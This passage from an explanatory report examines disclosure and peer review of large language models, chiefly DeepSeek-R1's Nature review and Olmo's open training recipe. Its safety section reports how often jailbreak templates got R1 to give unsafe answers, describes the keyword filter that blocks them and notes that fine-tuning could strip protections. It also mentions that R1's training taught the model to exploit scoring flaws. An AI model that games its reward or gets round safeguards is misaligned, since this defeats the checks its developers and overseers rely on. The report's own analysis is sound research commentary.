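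Copyright doesn't fully explain the secrecy, though. It gives a company no reason to hide the number of parameters or the type of chip, which OpenAI also withheld. The settlement came two and a half years after the GPT-4 report, so it helps explain why a company might withhold details now more than why OpenAI did so then. Secrecy also gives only partial protection, since a court can order a company to hand over its records. Legal risk probably adds to a habit that competition had already established, and mostly affects what companies disclose about their data.

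After the GPT-2 announcement, some people accused OpenAI of withholding the model to generate hype, an accusation that a former intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The decision did attract attention, but OpenAI may have made it for other reasons. The company's later release of the full weights fits its stated plan at least as well as it fits the accusation.

### Publishing first, review later

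Some of the causes don't involve secrecy. A developer can post a preprint or blog post the day it finishes a model, and customers, journalists and other researchers respond to that version before any review is complete. One of the GPT-3 referees was already complaining about "huge media highlights" that treated the model as general artificial intelligence. R1's release in January 2025 sent the US stock market down, and the model had been downloaded 10.9 million times by the day its *Nature* paper appeared.

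Academics accept peer review because their jobs and grants depend on reviewed publications. A company that sells a model has no comparable need. A preprint already establishes who did the work first, and a journal's approval comes too late to affect the launch.

Independent review comes late because it is slow compared with the pace of new models. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS gave referees four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, and the first round of summaries took until 22 July. Journals usually take longer. DeepSeek posted its R1 preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the reviewed paper on 17 September.

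Med-PaLM shows the problem most clearly. Google published its first results in December 2022. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* reports that Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023 and that the new model scored 85% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 18 points more than the first. *Nature* did not publish the paper on the original Med-PaLM until July, when Google already had a much better model.

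This delay explains why companies don't wait for review before a launch. It is a weaker reason for never seeking review, because a company can sell a model while its paper is under review, as DeepSeek did. The remaining obstacle is that staff must spend time answering detailed questions about a model that the company may be about to replace. A late review still has some value, since developers reuse much of a training recipe from one model to the next.

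### What NeurIPS asks of a new model

A company that did submit a flagship model to a conference might not have to reveal how it trained the model. NeurIPS, for example, rejects any paper submitted without its 16-question checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Referees consider the answers, but a no is generally not grounds for rejection.

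Four of the questions bear directly on training:

| Question | What authors should provide | Room for leaving things out |
|---|---|---|
| Can others reproduce the main results? | For a new model, either access to the model or a way to reproduce it | Access may be limited, for example to registered users |
| Are the data and code open? | Both, with the exact commands to run | "No" is acceptable, and missing code alone rarely justifies rejection |
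| Are the training and test details specified? | Data splits, settings and how the authors chose them | Only as much as readers need to understand the results |
| Is the compute specified? | Type of chip, memory and time for each run, plus an estimated total that covers failed experiments | "No" with a justification |

The "or" in the first row is important. Authors have to make their main experimental results reproducible. In a paper on a new model, these are usually test scores, which anyone who can query the model can check by running the tests again. For Wren, the small model trained on children's stories, a web page where visitors could question it would satisfy the requirement for its 62% reading score, but would not help anybody find out whether the order of the stories mattered. If the main claim were about the order, the authors would also have to describe the training. A company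 can avoid this requirement by claiming only that its model scores well.

NeurIPS has a sensible reason for the rule. It receives papers on algorithms, architectures, datasets and models, and a single standard would exclude a lot of useful work. Requiring the training data, for instance, would exclude researchers who work with medical records. It would also exclude papers on nearly every commercial model, and the field would learn even less about those models.

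Even with access to a model, researchers cannot always reproduce its published scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface for comparison with their own model, they could not reproduce its published results on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They suspected that OpenAI had run the test differently. On a test of hate-speech detection, they wondered whether the interface included safety controls that were not part of the original model. They could not check either explanation, because OpenAI controlled the model and could change it at any time. Downloadable weights avoid this problem, since a saved copy stays the same.

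### Referees without chips and buyers without questions

Referees' lack of computing power, sometimes given as the reason large models go unreviewed, limits what a review can establish but does not always prevent one. NeurIPS accepted the GPT-3 paper while conceding that almost nobody could repeat the work. The OPT training run took two months on 992 GPUs, so even a referee who owned such a cluster could not repeat it in the four weeks NeurIPS now allows for reading all their assigned papers. A company may reasonably conclude that such a limited review would add little to its credibility, which gives it less reason to seek one.

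Customers could push developers to seek review by refusing to buy unreviewed models, but there is little sign that they do, though the evidence is indirect. Millions of people downloaded R1 before any referee had approved the paper, and ChatGPT became widely known with no reviewed account of its training. Most buyers can try a model on their own work, and if it does the job well, they have little reason to ask about its data mixture. Such a trial won't reveal contamination or pirated books in the training data, but those problems mostly harm people other than the buyer.

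Even demanding users tend to require things other than independent review. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), a study of how well models make medical decisions, includes a table of candidate models with question marks for GPT-4's size and training data. The study tested only open-access models because of the terms attached to its hospital records. Those terms protected patients' data and did not concern whether anyone had reviewed the models.

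Some evidence suggests that customers can get answers when they want them. The top three companies in the transparency index sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate customers have compliance departments that send questionnaires, and a supplier that can't answer may lose the sale. However, suppliers describe their own work in these questionnaires, and a buyer who accepts the answers has not had anyone check them.

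## What peer review of DeepSeek-R1 checked and what it could not

Eight referees reviewed *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) before it appeared in *Nature*, eight months after the January 2025 preprint. The journal published the review exchanges alongside the paper. The main text is short, and most of the detail is in an 83-page Supplement. DeepSeek has revised the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), to match the journal version, so people who read it now may not realise how much the January text left out.

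### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company first turned it into an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, and didn't show it any worked solutions in this step. R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times. A program compared the model's final answers with the correct ones, or ran its code against test cases, and rewarded the attempts that succeeded. It also rewarded responses that set out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

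The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If r is the reward for one attempt, its score is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. Two other parts of the formula limit how much the model changes at once.

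If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the referees, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The method therefore works only if the base model can already answer some of the questions. V3-Base could answer some, scoring 15.6% at the start of training on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. By the end of training, R1-Zero scored 77.9%.

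The January preprint gave R1-Zero a lower final score of 71.0%, according to a Chinese translation by Chiao. Extra training may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's performance jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate most of a new set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on those, and finished with another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek waited until the last 400 steps to add rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness to those for correctness, because longer training on the added rewards taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

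### Test questions in the training data

*Nature*'s editorial on the paper lists contamination among the referees' concerns. DeepSeek responded with a description of its filter and with new tests.

DeepSeek's filter removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, it removed about six million texts from the pre-training data. For post-training, DeepSeek took its mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter can't catch reworded questions, and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated.

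The new tests are better evidence because they don't depend on the filter. The 2025 AIME took place after R1's release, so its questions could not have been in the training data. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15, compared with 12.0 for OpenAI's o1 and 6.2 for human participants. R1's score of 75% was less than one question below its 79.8% on the 2024 competition. Memorised answers are therefore very unlikely to explain R1's competition results, although the test had only 15 questions.

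DeepSeek also tested R1 on 366 problems from 93 competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them, compared with 24.7% for GPT-4o. This result is less conclusive because the base model's training data runs to July 2024 and may include discussions of contests held before then. Neither test does much to rule out contamination of the older general-knowledge benchmarks.

### Answers from OpenAI's models

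When R1 came out, media outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. DeepSeek states in the Supplement that the pre-training data consisted only of web pages and e-books and that it did not deliberately add synthetic data. It also acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

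An outsider can't check this without seeing the data. But DeepSeek did test a more general question, whether reinforcement learning can produce these gains without help from another reasoning model. It started with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1, so the base model could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

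So the method works without o1, at least to some extent. But 22% is far below 78%, and the experiment can't show where the rest of R1's ability came from. The result also seems to conflict with another passage in the Supplement, where DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The likely explanation is that Qwen2-Math had already been trained heavily on mathematics, which again suggests that the base model matters a great deal.

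DeepSeek's denial also covers only reasoning examples. About 200,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples are for other tasks, such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek reused some of them from the set it had built for DeepSeek-V3. The Supplement describes the kinds of task but doesn't give the source of each example.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's outputs. He thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the training method showed that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed those outputs. That inference is reasonable, but it can't establish whether DeepSeek used them.

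### Safety tests

The referees also found too little information about safety. According to the editorial, they noted that the paper did not estimate how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. DeepSeek added a safety report covering six public benchmarks, 50 languages and its own set of 1,120 questions in English and Chinese. It then combined those questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, instructions designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to assess whether each answer was unsafe, and in a sample these assessments matched human ones more than 95% of the time.

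| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

These figures are useful and rather unflattering to R1, and the public would probably not have them without the review. The paper's main text is more favorable, concluding that the model by itself is moderately safe and comparable with GPT-4o. That is fair for plain questions and for the tests in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o.

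The filter looks for keywords in the user's question and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review. It works mostly by refusing, and the system refused 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts with the filter on. DeepSeek's own service uses this filter, but anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 alone unless they build something similar. The comparison with closed models somewhat favors those models, since their results include whatever filters their developers run.

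DeepSeek did not fully answer the referees' question about building an unsafe model from R1. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could remove the model's protections, but the five parts of the safety report include no test of how much fine-tuning that would take.

### Describing a model as if it were a person

Scientific American reported that DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to the referees, but the published paper still presents an "aha moment", in which R1-Zero interrupts a calculation with "Wait, wait" and starts again. The paper also still refers to "the power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.

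R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 usually writes "I". In the Supplement, DeepSeek says it chose this style because users find it more engaging, and that it hired annotators to make R1-Zero's reasoning more conversational. It also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it doesn't show the model has human-like intelligence.

DeepSeek's evidence for self-reflection is a count of ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, then spiked after about step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning a new kind of reflection. But the length limit was doubled at step 8,200, at about the same time as the spike, and longer answers give the model more room to reconsider. Both explanations could be true, and separating them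 would take a controlled comparison in which the limit stayed the same.

Kambhampati remained unconvinced after the paper came out. He told Science News that the training rewards every part of a successful attempt, including detours and dead ends. So a correct answer doesn't prove that the model reached it through the steps it wrote. Publishing more training details wouldn't settle this, because the question is how the finished model works.

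### Settings, hours and dollars

The paper describes the reinforcement learning in unusual detail for a widely used commercial model. For R1-Zero, the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model had a coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek replaced that copy every 400 steps. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are, was 1. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues also give separate settings for both rounds of reinforcement learning on R1, and report lowering the temperature to 0.7 in the second round because higher values led to incoherent text.

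The fine-tuning set contained 804,745 examples, of which 395,285 were mathematics, 211,129 were code and 177,812 were general. Science, technology and logic made up the remaining 20,519. DeepSeek published samples of this data and of the questions used for reinforcement learning, but not the complete sets.

The Supplement also contains the first public figure for R1's cost:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
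|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, written as "64*8". HyperAI's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* reported 648, apparently because the multiplication sign was dropped. The GPU hours in the table are consistent with 512 chips. R1-Zero took about 198 hours, and 512 × 198 is 101,376 GPU hours. For R1, DeepSeek gives both "about 4 days" and "roughly 80 hours". Four days is 96 hours, but 80 hours on 512 chips is 40,960 GPU hours, which is in line with the table.

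The $294,000 total covers only the computing for the final post-training runs, at an assumed rental price, though some headlines presented it as the cost of making the model. It leaves out the base model on which R1 was built, which cost about $6 million. The $294,000 is less than 5% of the two combined. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had also excluded earlier research from the $6 million. The R1 figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, unsuccessful attempts with smaller models, and the cost of staff and annotators. These omissions don't make the figure false, but they mean it can't be compared with another company's total development budget. IBM's itemised costs for Granite 3 showed that the final run can be a small part of the total cost.

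### A count that doesn't add up

Readers can also use the published settings to check the size of the dataset. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. Guo and colleagues state that this was 1.6 epochs, or passes through the data, so the dataset should have contained 332,800 / 1.6 = 208,000 questions.

The Supplement lists far fewer:

| Type of question | Number |
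|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 |
| Code | 17,000 |
| Science and technology | 22,000 |
| Logic | 15,000 |
| Reasoning subtotal | 80,000 |
| General (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 66,000 |
| Total | 146,000 |

R1-Zero trained only on reasoning questions, so the relevant number seems to be 80,000. At that size, 10,400 steps would be about 4.2 passes, not 1.6. The text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 harmlessness questions, which the table may already include. Even if these are all extra and R1-Zero also used the general questions, the total would be 166,000, which is still too few for 1.6 passes.

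The gap between the figures is too large to be rounding. The most innocent explanation is that the table describes the data for R1, and R1-Zero had a larger set that DeepSeek didn't list. This is possible because the Supplement describes the table's contents as "RL data" and mentions R1 by name only when discussing the general questions. DeepSeek may also have changed the dataset during the run or counted epochs differently.

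The discrepancy matters to anyone trying to repeat the training, because using 80,000 questions four times each could give different results from using 208,000 once or twice each. It is no reason to doubt R1's test scores, which anyone can measure. It also shows a limit of the review. The paper contains well over a thousand numbers, and after eight referees and the journal's editors worked on it, at least one simple multiplication is still unexplained.

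### What the referees could test

R1's weights were public, so the referees, like anyone else, could run the model themselves. This put them in a much better position than they would have been in with GPT-4, whose weights were not public. They had no comparable way to examine R1's training data or the record of its training run.

| Claim | Evidence | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
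| R1 reaches the reported test scores | Public weights and descriptions of the tests | Fully, by running the tests |
| R1 alone is easy to jailbreak | Public weights and DeepSeek's results | Largely, by attacking the model |
| Memorised questions don't explain the competition scores | The AIME held after R1's release | Well supported by new evidence |
| Reinforcement learning works without o1's outputs | The experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B | Supported for a small model |
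| Reinforcement learning, and not pre-training, taught R1-Zero to reason | Scores before and after training | Partly, because the base model's data is private |
| DeepSeek did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs | DeepSeek's statement | Taken on trust |
| The filter removed test questions from the pre-training data | A description of the filter | Taken on trust |
| The final runs took 147,000 GPU hours | Figures that are consistent with one another | Taken on trust |

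The paper's main scientific contribution is its claim about how R1-Zero learned to reason, which can't be assessed independently of the private training data. DeepSeek acknowledges in the Supplement that the base model had seen a large amount of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% may therefore reflect new strategies or ones the model had already learned from the web, a difficulty Ettinger and colleagues raised about open-weight models in general. DeepSeek's own conclusion, that pre-trained models have substantial potential for reasoning, fits the second interpretation better.

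### The critics and the referees

A researcher in AI governance later published a critical review of the DeepSeek-R1 paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained the reasons in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The main complaint is that the Supplement gives the number of mathematics problems but doesn't explain where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, whether they were biased or who owned the copyright. The critic compares this to a chemist not naming the reagents. The critic also objects that the safety tests were static, whereas real attackers adapt, and that the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible when the model causes harm.

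The complaint about data is largely right, although DeepSeek does name some sources. Its programming problems included 5,151 from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site. But the paper does not disclose enough for anyone to reassemble the mathematics set, let alone the 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data.

The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the team behind the transparency index, reached a similar verdict. It takes the Supplement into account and gives DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquired its data, which public datasets it used, how its web crawler works and where it licensed data. The report also quotes a page on DeepSeek's website that mentions proprietary datasets licensed from other companies, but the Supplement describes the pre-training data as web pages and e-books only. Both statements could be true if the licensed material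 was the e-books, or if DeepSeek used it for other models, but readers have to guess. DeepSeek did earn points for describing its synthetic data, and Stanford CRFM credits the *Nature* paper with making clear which models generated which data.

DeepSeek tested R1 against jailbreaks, and they worked alarmingly well. But the objection about safety is still partly right, because DeepSeek used a fixed set of templates, and an attacker who could keep adjusting the wording might do even better. A technical paper seems an odd place to settle legal responsibility.

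The referees who have spoken publicly defend the process without claiming that it verified everything. Tunstall called it "a very welcome precedent" and argued that a model's risks are hard to judge if companies share little about how they made it. Kambhampati said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve the method. Huan Sun, who was not a referee, found DeepSeek's answer about OpenAI's outputs as convincing as one could expect in a publication. That is probably correct, since referees in most fields assume that authors are honest about their raw data and look for mistakes in what the authors did with it.

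### The dispute over Google's breast-cancer model

Researchers had already argued in *Nature* about how much a reviewed AI paper must disclose. In January 2020, the journal published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, in which McKinney and colleagues at Google and several medical institutions described a model that reads mammograms. They tested it on scans from more than 25,000 women in the UK and about 3,000 in the US. In both countries, the model missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the doctors who had originally read the scans.

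The paper had passed peer review, but Google released neither the model nor the code. The authors said that the training code depended too heavily on the company's internal systems to be released, and that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, which *Nature* published that October. They found that the description left out basic settings. The system combined three neural networks, and for some of them the original paper didn't give the learning rate or the length of training. They argued that without the code and these details, other scientists could neither reproduce the model nor properly examine it, which undermined the original paper's scientific value. They accepted that patients' scans need protection, but pointed out that this doesn't prevent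 publishing code.

McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue. They published an addendum with more of the missing details and argued that most of the important components were already available in public software. They said the remaining code mainly moved data around Google's computers and would be of little use to others. They still declined to release the model, partly because of patients' privacy and partly because they considered it a future medical device that regulators should assess before anyone used it.

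The critics were right about the settings, and Google more or less conceded this in the addendum. Google had a better case for withholding the scans and perhaps the model. The episode shows that referees can approve a paper without checking whether it describes the method completely enough to follow. Other specialists noticed that the learning rates were missing because they tried to read the paper as a set of instructions.

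DeepSeek published R1's learning rates and, more importantly, its weights, so a laboratory that doubts R1's scores can download the model and test it. A hospital that wanted to test Google's medical imaging system on its own scans in 2020 would have needed Google's cooperation. The training data stayed private in both cases, but DeepSeek had a weaker excuse because web pages and mathematics problems are less sensitive than medical records.

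### Which models have followed

*Nature* has published few papers on large models since R1's. In January 2026, it published one on Emu3, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that handles text, images and video by predicting the next token in all three. The reviewed version appeared about 16 months after the academy posted the preprint in September 2024, twice as long as R1's took. The journal has also published Ai2's method for Bolmo.

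In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaProof, a closed system that writes formal mathematical proofs. AlphaProof is a specialised research project rather than a product like Gemini. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a peer-reviewed journal paper on how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had trained any of their leading general-purpose models.

Developers had already released the weights for R1, Emu3 and Bolmo, so journal review has mostly covered models that outsiders could examine anyway. Referees could review a closed model if its developer gave them private access. They could then test the scores, but readers would have to rely on the referees for checks they can do themselves with R1.

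## What must be disclosed to train a model again

DeepSeek published R1's weights and dozens of its settings, but nobody outside the company could train R1 again, mainly because the data is private. Ai2 disclosed much more about Olmicro, a set of five small language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, released on 30 November 2026 for researchers who study how models learn. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the training data, the code, the test results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pre-training the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university department could plausibly repeat it.

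Olmicro is the newest fully open release in the Olmo line. The report on the larger Olmo 3 is also useful because it describes each step of data preparation, including the thresholds of individual filters.

### Data sources and filters

A training recipe starts with a list of data sources and the date of each copy, because anyone who knows the name and date of a public snapshot can download the same text. Ettinger and colleagues name 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, from mid-2013 to late 2024. The encyclopedia articles they used date from March 2023, and the mathematical web pages from no later than September 2024.

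The academic PDFs are harder to collect again because Ai2 found them, 238 million in all, with its own crawler. The crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers what to avoid. A second crawl under the same rules would find different files, since publishers keep adding, moving and withdrawing papers, so outsiders need the documents themselves, not just a description.

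Filters decide which documents survive. Ettinger and colleagues list how many web pages each step removed:

| Filter | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | 2.3 billion |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 billion |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 billion |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 billion |
| Boilerplate and lines of numbers | 7.1 billion |
| Not in English | 6.2 billion |
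| Suspicious sentences | 9.3 billion |

The length limits alone removed about two-fifths of the pages. If a developer writes only "we removed low-quality pages", outsiders have to guess these limits, and a wrong guess could add or remove tens of billions of pages. The best record of a filter is its code. If the filter uses a trained classifier, outsiders also need the classifier and its threshold. For example, the Olmo team kept pages that its language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English.

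Some filters depend on other companies' models. The Olmo team sorted web pages into 24 topics with a small classifier, which it trained partly on 506,746 examples that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had labelled. Ai2 has released the classifier, so anyone can sort pages the same way. But if OpenAI withdraws those two models, nobody will be able to reproduce the labels.

### Duplicates

"We removed near-duplicates" can also mean many things. The Olmo team broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. It measured the similarity of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair among 12.7 billion documents would take too long, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash to find pairs that were likely to be similar.

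MinHash gives each document a list of numbers, here 26 groups of 11, in such a way that two documents agree on any one number with probability s. The program treats them as a likely pair if all 11 numbers match in at least one group. The chance of this is

P = 1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶.

P is about 90% for two documents with a similarity of 0.8, but only about 9% for two with a similarity of 0.6. The team then checked the likely pairs more carefully and kept the most recent version of each document. The same program would keep a noticeably different collection if the number of groups were different, so an outsider needs both numbers as well as the name of the method.

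A last step removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as menus and legal notices, from within documents. This cut another 14% of the text and left 9.7 billion web documents.

### Mixture and order

Two teams that start from the same cleaned documents can still train on very different data. Ai2 had 9.3 trillion tokens from all its sources and built a training set of 5.9 trillion by leaving some documents out and repeating others. It divided the web pages by topic and then into 20 levels of quality, which made 480 groups, and gave the higher-quality groups a larger share of the training set.

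Ai2 used small models to choose each data category's share of the training mixture. Each small model had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Ai2 ran about five of them for every category, and limited any category to roughly four to seven repeats in the final mixture. An outsider needs only the final shares to train a similar model, but would also need the small models' results to test whether the method finds good mixtures.

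Developers must also disclose the order of the data, either as a complete list or as the shuffling code plus its seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Without the order, nobody could test a claim like the one about Wren, whose makers said that easy stories should come first. Order can matter even when the developer makes no claim about it. For example, Ai2 ran the second stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo's training twice, with the same data in two different orders, and averaged the resulting weights, so a rerun would need both orders.

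Access to the data is also useful to people who don't plan to train a model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that an outside team traced Olmo's ability to reason about social situations to its training data, and found that writing with a lot of dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence. Ai2 has an interest in promoting such examples, but outsiders could not do this kind of study on R1.

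### Tokeniser, architecture and initial values

The tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens and gives each kind of token a number. Developers record it as a file containing the vocabulary and the splitting rules. Olmo 3 uses Olmo 2's tokeniser, which Ai2 derived from an OpenAI tokeniser. A model's weights are useless without its tokeniser, because the model would receive the wrong numbers. Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, since text that one splits into 5.5 trillion tokens might become 5 trillion or 6 trillion with another. For its small experiments, the Olmo team avoided this problem by dividing a model's prediction error by the number of bytes in the answer, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

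A faithful rerun of the Olmo data preparation needs a second tokeniser too. The team used an older OpenAI one to look for duplicates.

Architecture is the easiest item for outsiders to get right, at least for open-weight models, which come with a configuration file and code to run them. The larger Olmo 3 has 64 layers, and in three out of four, each token can use information only from the previous 4,096 tokens. Olmicro repeats a block of five layers, four of which store a running summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory and one of which can use information from every earlier token.

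Small details of an architecture can still have large effects. Each layer takes an input x, computes f(x), and adds the result to x. Olmo 3 rescales the result before adding it, which gives x + Norm(f(x)). Olmicro also rescales the input, which gives x + Norm(f(Norm(x))). Park (2026) explains why in *Olmicro*, a Korean-language summary of the technical report. Olmicro has gates that control how much information passes through some layers. Ai2 estimates that without the extra rescaling, most gates in the deeper layers of the 2.7-billion-parameter model would start out almost fully open or fully closed. A diagram of the architecture would probably omit the extra rescaling.

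Before training, a model's weights are mostly random numbers, and the developer chooses how widely they vary. The developer can record the rule and random seed used to generate them, or save a copy of the untrained model. Without the seed or the copy, an outsider can still train a model that is probably about as good, but it will have different weights and, because of chance variation between runs, slightly different scores.

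### Optimiser, learning rate and batch size

Outsiders need to know which optimiser turned the model's errors into changes to its weights, along with its settings, the batch size and the full schedule of learning rates. Some of the settings for the two sizes of Olmo 3 were:

| Pre-training setting | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 2,000 updates | 2,000 updates |
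| Highest learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Final learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tokens in each update | 4.2 million | 8.4 million |
| Total tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |

A learning rate means little without the batch size. Ettinger and colleagues call it unintuitive that the larger model has the higher learning rate, and say that its larger batches partly compensate. They also report the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size. For the smaller model, this was 2.15 × 10⁻¹⁴ at its highest in pre-training and 2.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the next stage. It barely changed because the team halved the batch size as well as cutting the highest learning rate by almost a third. A reader who knew only the learning rates would think the second stage was much gentler.

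The schedule says how the rate changes over time. After the warm-up, Olmo 3 follows a cosine curve:

r = r₁ + ½(r₀ − r₁)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here r₀ is the highest rate, r₁ is the lowest, t is the number of tokens so far and T is the planned total. The formula depends on T, so an outsider must know both the planned and the actual length of training.

Optimisers usually also keep running averages of past adjustments for each weight. If someone resumes training from the weights alone, the optimiser has to rebuild those averages. A developer can avoid this by releasing the full training state. Ai2 promises "every intermediate checkpoint and full training state" on *Olmicro*, the download page for the models.

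Olmo 3's optimiser kept its averages from one stage to the next. For Olmicro, Ai2 lowers the learning rate to zero at the end of each stage and starts the next with a fresh optimiser. Park points out that researchers can therefore take any pre-training checkpoint and start their own second stage from it.

Checkpoints also let people study training without repeating it. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid, a closely related model with a different architecture, at 30 matching points in training and on six kinds of text. At every point and for every kind of text, the hybrid's advantage in prediction error was larger on one group of tokens than across all tokens. According to the paper, checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so this isn't the same as repeating the experiment 30 times. Still, the final weights alone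 could not have shown whether the pattern held throughout training.

### Number formats and software

Computers round numbers, and the amount of rounding depends on the format. Olmo 3 was trained in bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 because rounding discards each 1, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

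The order of addition therefore affects the result, and that order depends on how the developer divides the work among the chips. For the larger Olmo 3, the team arranged 1,024 GPUs in 16 groups of 64. Someone with 256 GPUs would have to divide the work differently and would get slightly different sums. Programs usually do long additions in a more precise format, so the differences start out much smaller than in this example. But they can grow over the roughly 656,000 updates in the run.

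The software matters for the same reason. Ettinger and colleagues used PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, together with custom code for some operations. A new version of either could change the order of the arithmetic. Ai2 has since changed its training code as well. Wiggers (2026) announced in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that the October release redesigned the part that trains mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A developer can deal with this by recording the exact version of every program, or by saving all the programs together in a form that others can run.

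Most outsiders don't need this much detail. Someone building a similar model needs to know that the original was trained in bfloat16, but not how the sums were divided among the 1,024 chips.

### Changes during the run

Developers rarely follow their own plan to the end, so outsiders also need a log of what they changed. The smaller Olmo 3 began on a schedule for 5 trillion tokens, and the team stretched the second half to reach 5.93 trillion. The team planned to train the larger model on 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion. It also doubled the number of GPUs partway through that run, and sometimes made the code faster during training.

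A report that the developer writes afterwards is no substitute for the code and logs. Even the Olmo 3 report contains figures that don't match:

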